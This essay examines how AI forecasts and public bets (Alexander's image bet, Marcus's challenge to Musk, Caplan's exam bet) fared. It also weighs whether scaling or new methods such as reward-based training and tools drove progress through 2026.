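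A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, followed between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 people, including experts in fields such as AI and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. Participants had an incentive to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much.

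One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to this outcome and to the scores that models reached on three benchmarks.

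| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but four are stronger evidence. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Those odds exaggerate the error, since anyone who underestimates AI in general will be wrong on all four questions. The experts still clearly did better than the superforecasters on AI, though the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects.

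The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Expecting little change is usually a good habit, but it probably explains much of the superforecasters' error about AI.

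People who follow AI closely and expect fast progress also make forecasts that turn out too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster found by early March that one of their mid-January predictions for 2026, about the length of software task that AI could do, was already too low. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence that its author doubted scaling.

### The fox with the lipstick

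Unlike survey respondents, people who bet on their predictions lose money if they are wrong, though usually not much. In June 2022 Scott Alexander argued that image generators would soon learn to follow complicated instructions. A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence, and the two bet $100 on it.

Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, including one for a 3D picture of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was "correct in every particular." Branwen would judge any dispute.

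OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the best-known image generator at the time, usually included all the right objects but combined them wrongly, for example by putting the lipstick on the astronaut. In September 2022 Alexander tried Google's Imagen, asking for robots because it would not generate people, and claimed victory in a post called *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected that the pictures weren't right. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, had its staff grade the pictures, and they accepted only one. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the robot farmer didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

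| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Branwen agreed that he had won |

Grading was a matter of opinion even with such detailed terms. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader's assessment, counted four passes for that model. In the final round, Branwen had to decide whether a basketball was red and accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

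Vitor lost, so his prediction was wrong on the terms he had agreed. But Alexander's original prediction, made before the bet, was that such problems would "go away with a few months of future research". It took nearly three years, so that prediction was wrong too, and he won because the deadline was so much more generous. (Vitor had also reminded him of an earlier miss. In 2020 Alexander had expected GPT-like models to have 100 trillion parameters by about 2022.)

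The test was also lenient about reliability, because a model that draws a scene correctly only one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries. But GPT-4o got every picture right on the first try.

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won but denied that this showed mastery of combining parts into wholes. Marcus had stayed out of the bet because he thought it was stupid. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have got into the training data. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had found a similar limit with a prompt for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key.

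Marcus predicted that people would still find such failures easily in late 2027, because he thinks language models have built-in limits. The prediction is still open and will be hard to score without an agreed meaning for "easily". Finding the failures also wouldn't show that the limits were built in.

### Five tests for 2029

Marcus had proposed his own bet at the end of May 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered to bet $100,000. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them. Other people added money, and the pool reached $500,000 within days (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on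 a website, but Musk never replied.

Nobody has run the five tests under agreed rules, so the right-hand column is an informal judgement.

| What AI would have to do | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives | Probably close. Leading models accept video, but a fair test needs a film that nobody has summarised online |
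| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met, depending on what counts as "reliably". A whole novel fits into a leading model's input |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Not met. Brooks had seen no plausible demonstration even of robots carrying parcels indoors |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unclear. Models write programs of that length, but few programs that long are free of bugs, whoever writes them |
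| Turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Close or already met. Mathematicians use OpenAI's Codex and Math Inc.'s Gauss to convert new proofs, though "any" is a lot to ask |

Marcus looks likely to be right about the cook and wrong about the novel. The overall result could depend on how strictly someone reads "accurately" in the film prediction and "arbitrary" in the proof prediction. He set no pass mark and named no judge because he expected to settle the ground rules with Musk. In June 2024 he added that a single system would have to pass all three tests. This is a sensible reading of "general", but it makes the bet harder for Musk's side to win. Marcus could not have added the condition alone if Musk had accepted the bet in 2022. All five predictions are formally open until 2029.

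In 2024, after Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, Marcus offered him a second bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't take that bet either. Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that Musk was wise to decline, because to win, Marcus and his partner would have needed only one intellectual task that the best people could do and AI could not. Marcus would have won easily by that standard, so his prediction, though right, carried little risk.

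### Six economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had won public bets for nearly two decades, often against people whose claims he thought exaggerated. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics exam, he bet against AI. He wrote in *AI Bet!* that he did so because at least 95 per cent of new technologies were greatly oversold.

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, bet $500 against Caplan. By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI system of Barnett's choice, with one attempt at each, and mark its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the system gets an A or A-minus on at least five. Because Caplan marks the exams, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an unfair exam with an earlier one. Barnett paid his $500 in advance, on terms adjusted for expected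 inflation.

OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two months later. It got an A on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Caplan wondered whether it had been lucky or the exam had been in its training data, so he gave it the midterm for a new course with no earlier exams. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A, and beat every student. "This is the real deal," he wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

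In one question, a government can save 800,000 years of life in a pandemic by lowering everyone's quality of life by 1 per cent for a year, and GPT-4 had to work out how large the population must be before the costs outweigh the benefits. It divided 800,000 by 0.01, answered 80 million and got full marks. It lost most marks on a question about universal basic income, partly because it was less critical of the idea than Caplan is. A reader complained that he was marking it down for its politics.

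The bet is formally still open, because it requires five good exam results and there have been only two, but Caplan will almost certainly lose. When he announced the bet, a commenter pointed out a weakness in his reasoning: someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right about 95 per cent of the time but will miss every technology that matters.

Barnett had made the same kind of mistake. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet, at even odds, that at most one milestone on a list would be reached by the start of 2026. The list, quoted in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, included scores above 80 per cent on every MMLU subject and above 90 per cent on MATH. They conceded early and paid. Barnett wrote in a comment on Manifold that he had expected AI progress to take longer than it did, and hadn't noticed that existing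 trends pointed to his losing the bet.

### The bets nobody took

The two sides of a bet have to agree on exact wording, a date and usually a judge. Most of the predictions in essays and interviews lacked these. Brooks's list has exact wording and dates, but he grades it himself. Alexander's first claim of victory is an example of what can happen when someone with an interest in the result grades it.

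Bets are also a poor guide to how common an opinion was, because people bet only when they disagree about something they can define. Vitor, Caplan and Barnett all underestimated AI, but three people who chose to bet aren't a representative sample of skeptics. Some refusals to bet are more informative than others. Musk's silence might mean he doubted his own forecast, or only that $500,000 was too little to interest him. Alexander's refusal of Marcus's GPT-4 bet showed only that the two agreed about the outcome.

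What a bet reveals about someone's beliefs also depends on the odds. Taking a bet at even odds reveals only that you think you will probably win. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000 against $240,000 that American GDP per person will grow by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. They should expect to profit if they think the chance is above 20 per cent. If they lose, many people will say they were wrong to expect explosive growth, although they may have thought it unlikely all along. A commenter under a post by Caplan (2016) made this point about the economist Tyler Cowen, who had lost a bet on unemployment to Caplan after claiming only that his chance of being right was better than 9 per cent.

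Stating a probability avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require an opponent. When Alexander turned down the GPT-4 bet in 2022, he published his own probabilities. He gave a 66 per cent chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old. He was 90 per cent sure that the first AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and 66 per cent sure that it would also do without the deliberately added symbolic systems that Marcus wanted. But he gave only a 40 per cent chance that it would need no further change of paradigm. On that point Alexander, one of scaling's best-known defenders, was closer to the majority in the NLP survey than to the view most researchers attributed to half their colleagues.

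## Whether scale or new methods overcame the limits

Most researchers in the 2022 survey thought that larger networks would keep improving but would need new methods to solve the hardest problems. The need for new methods is the skeptics' strongest claim, because the leading companies added some in 2024 and progress sped up. People still disagree about whether these were the methods skeptics had asked for, and whether they replaced scaling or extended it.

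### What the skeptics thought was missing

Marcus thought the missing ingredient was symbol manipulation, which hybrid systems would supply.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, had given a different answer in a talk at NeurIPS in December 2019. He borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, the fast, intuitive thinking people use to recognise a face, and System 2, the slow, deliberate thinking they use to work out 17 × 24. Bengio thought deep learning was good only at System 1. He wanted networks that could attend to a few concepts at a time, reason in sequence and learn about causes. He expected to build these from neural networks, without going back to symbolic programs.

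By early 2023, skeptics in the AI safety community were arguing that steady improvement with scale is encouraging only if a method can reach its goal with a feasible amount of data and computing power. Their example was a program that stores every passage it reads and, given a prompt, outputs whichever word most often came next. This program also improves with more text, and with enough of it would predict as well as possible. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word passages, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. The skeptics also suspected that networks resemble fixed circuits, while general reasoning needs something more like a program with variables. They pointed out that GPT-3 could play decent chess but couldn't solve a small maze described in words, which suggested that it had memorised chess positions rather than learned to search.

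None of these claims specified a deadline or a threshold for success. Marcus made the riskiest claim, because a solution that used only neural networks would count against his view and in favour of Bengio's.

### The disappointments of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," he said. His view carried weight because he had been one of the strongest believers in text prediction. The same month, The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Marcus (2025) collected other remarks from the period in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. The investor Marc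 Andreessen said models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said scaling laws "are not physical laws", much as Marcus had in 2022.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Less than two months later, it announced that it would stop offering the model to developers. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. o1, a reasoning model released two months before GPT-4.5, scored 142.5. Both scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post.

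GPT-4.5 still improved on GPT-4o, which scored only 127. Its gain in pre-training was also close to what the scaling law predicts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used about three times the compute of GPT-4. With the scaling exponent from 2020, that should cut the loss by about 5 per cent. The loss on OpenAI's own code, which is only roughly comparable, fell by about 4 per cent. People were disappointed because they had hoped for another leap like GPT-4, which would have taken a much larger increase in compute.

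The pause in pre-training progress was real, however, and it continued after the 2024 reports. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress between them came from later stages of training. OpenAI may not have corrected these figures for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so uncorrected figures would hide some improvement.

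Anthropic's figures have a similar flat stretch. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The loss started falling again in 2026, to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

Sutskever was right about the models of 2024, but the plateau was temporary. Raschka maintained throughout 2025 that pre-training had become boring, not that it was plateauing, because reward-based training was getting most of the attention. That shift in attention probably explains much of the plateau, since companies that had found a cheaper way to improve their models had less reason to pay for the next big pre-training run.

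### What the companies added

The most important addition was rewarding models for correct answers. For example, a model writes 16 solutions to a maths problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The learning algorithm then makes the tokens in the successful solutions more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. This requires only the known answer, so people don't have to write out the reasoning. For programming problems, the reward comes from running the code against tests.

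In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had further trained a large pre-trained network using only such rewards, without any human examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, with no change in the number of parameters. During training, the model learned to write much longer solutions and recheck its own steps.

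Reward-based training can improve a model only on problems it already solves occasionally. In 1,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 20 tries will produce about 50 successes to learn from, while one that succeeds once in a million will almost certainly produce none. Better pre-training therefore lets reward-based training work on more problems.

Companies also began to use more computation for each answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering, and a user can run it several times on the same problem and take the most common result. Doing this with 64 attempts per question raised the DeepSeek model's score from 71.0 to 86.7 per cent.

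The third addition was tools. A model asked for the thousandth prime number can write a short program, run it and copy out the answer, 7,919, instead of trying to calculate it in text. The interpreter that runs the program is ordinary symbolic software.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason, according to Epoch AI. This comparison slightly overstates the gains from reasoning, because companies have put less effort into models that don't reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, so either that date is imprecise or something else was also improving.

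### Dividing the credit

To separate scale from method, you need a measure of ability that works across many years, but most benchmarks are useful only for a short time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form, their model is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a describes how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through others that took both.

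Ho and colleagues then combined the capability scores with estimates of training compute. According to Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they found that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year, or 216-fold over three years. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so at that rate developers could match it three years later with about 10²³, less than a third of what GPT-3 used.

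Meanwhile, the training compute of leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Multiplied by the gain from better methods, this was equivalent to compute growing about 27-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the natural one for a power law, better methods account for about 54 per cent of that growth and more compute for 46 per cent.

Even this calculation may overstate the contribution of new methods, because it counts only the computing used in training. When a reasoning model scores higher because it writes 20,000 tokens before answering, the calculation counts the gain as better software, though much of it comes from the extra computing used to generate those tokens.

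Other estimates are much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a range of 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that this range depends on including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. Any later model therefore looks very efficient by comparison.

In his December 2026 post, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. His main evidence is that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used modest training compute, many of them far below 10²⁶ operations. That figure covers both pre-training and reward-based training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so they were better than Grok 4, which had used at least five times as much compute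 about a year earlier. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

This is the best direct evidence that method matters more than size. But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the word "most" doesn't rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If they did, Anthropic's strongest models also came from its biggest training runs.

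Dividing the credit between scale and new methods is also hard in principle, because many methods are worthwhile only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. In it, a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parts for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only on small models would see little reason to use it. Most of the fourfold gain requires both the method and the scale, so there is no correct way to divide it between them. Chain-of-thought prompting is a real example of a method that helped large models most.

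Finding better methods takes compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

With ten times the computing and the same researchers, progress would be about 2.8 (10^0.45) times as fast. The exponents are guesses, but the logic is sound, because researchers can't tell which of their ideas work without testing them. Although Kaplan emphasizes algorithms, he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figures give little support to skeptics who said in 2022 that buying more chips was a dead end.

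### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a good test because skeptics had long doubted that networks could reason, and a proof is either valid or not. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people improved on the result within weeks.

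Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named October's events "The Mathocalypse". They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to hard problems. In an earlier post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson had listed ten other open problems that an internal OpenAI model had solved.

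On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. His attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code and found every step valid. People still had to check that the statement proved in the code was the Riemann hypothesis,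 which Lean couldn't do, as Yates (2026) had explained on the day of the announcement in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

A network paired with a proof checker such as Lean is a hybrid system, so Lean's role here matters to the dispute about scaling. Marcus has a strong case if Lean helped find the proof, but a weaker one if it only confirmed a proof the network had found.

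MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the discovery. Alpöge chose the direction, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. In this account, the ideas came from a person and a neural network. Lean probably also helped a great deal to complete the proof, since it is hard to see how anyone could produce 17 million valid lines without running the checker repeatedly.

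Other results show that a proof checker isn't always necessary. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by searching for proofs in Lean, using the checker as part of the search. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language, without a checker. People can also follow some of the proofs of 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the October proof of that hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

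The proofs are weaker evidence about model size because several came from unreleased models, and outsiders don't know how large those models are or how much computing they used on each problem. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, which suggests that the amount of computing still mattered.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

In early 2025, Marcus wrote in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that events had vindicated his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, that the need for new techniques supported a central claim of the essay, and that hallucinations and reasoning errors persisted. He also counted DeepSeek's R1 model as a success for "neurosymbolic" methods, his term for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods, because its training used a "rule-based reward system".

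He was right about pure scaling. He was answering people like Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who had written in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Few people would defend that today if it means only bigger pre-training runs. (De Freitas had included making models "compute efficient" among the remaining tasks, so even he was not relying on size alone.)

The argument that R1 is a hybrid is much weaker. The rule that compares R1's answers with the correct ones is used during training and isn't part of the finished model. If that rule makes R1 a hybrid, then the 2012 ImageNet classifier was one too, because a fixed rule compared its answers with the correct labels. Marcus had called for systems that store knowledge in symbols and reason with them, whereas R1 reasons in ordinary text that a transformer produces.

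Pachocki argues the opposite, though not in reply to Marcus. He writes that the newer methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. DeepSeek's experiment supports this, because the rewards worked on a network that could already solve some of the problems. But training with those rewards raised the same network's score from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent with no change to its pre-training, so most of the ability that users got depended on the new step.

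Marcus has a better case when models use tools. Program interpreters and proof checkers are symbolic systems, and they have made neural networks much more reliable at tasks where these tools apply. LeCun has similarly stopped counting models that search and check their work as "pure".

In February 2025, Marcus also predicted that the new methods would help mainly with mathematics and programming, where a computer can produce unlimited verified examples, and would be unlikely to work well in the open-ended real world. This was partly right. Williams still thinks a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and struggle to plan a wedding, and Epoch AI's test on its own office work also suggests such a gap. But GPT-6 Astra's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't fit the prediction, because it had to discover their rules and goals by playing.

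### Two meanings of scaling

Whether scale or new methods overcame the limits depends on what "scaling" means. In the 2020 papers, it meant more parameters, data and compute for pre-training. Many people now use the word for any increase in neural network compute, including compute for reward-based training and for generating long answers.

| Claim | Scaling means larger pre-training runs | Scaling means more computing at any stage |
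|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: scale is not enough, and AI needs symbolic parts | Partly right: something new was needed, but it was mostly neural | Partly right: interpreters and proof checkers help, but networks can also reason without them |
| Bengio, 2019: networks need deliberate reasoning | Right | Partly right: existing transformers learned it through rewards, without the new designs he favoured |
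| Safety skeptics, 2023: scaling will not lead to general intelligence at a practical cost | Still open, but looking right | Still open |
| De Freitas, 2022: only scale matters now | Wrong | Still open, and much more plausible |

Even the strict verdicts are provisional. Nobody has trained an ordinary language model with a hundred times the compute of Grok 4 and no reward-based training, so nobody knows what one could do. There is little reason to spend money on such a model when a cheaper method exists.

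Under the broad meaning of "scaling", almost every advance in deep learning counts, because almost every one uses more computing somewhere. Hardly anything could then disprove the claim that scaling works. Marcus's broad use of "neurosymbolic" makes his view similarly hard to refute.

The view that safety skeptics attacked in 2023 fell between the two extremes, because it allowed for minor additions to existing methods. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's extra training at about $294,000, roughly 5 per cent of the $5.6 million it reported for pre-training the underlying network. This addition was minor in cost but had a major effect on what the model could do.
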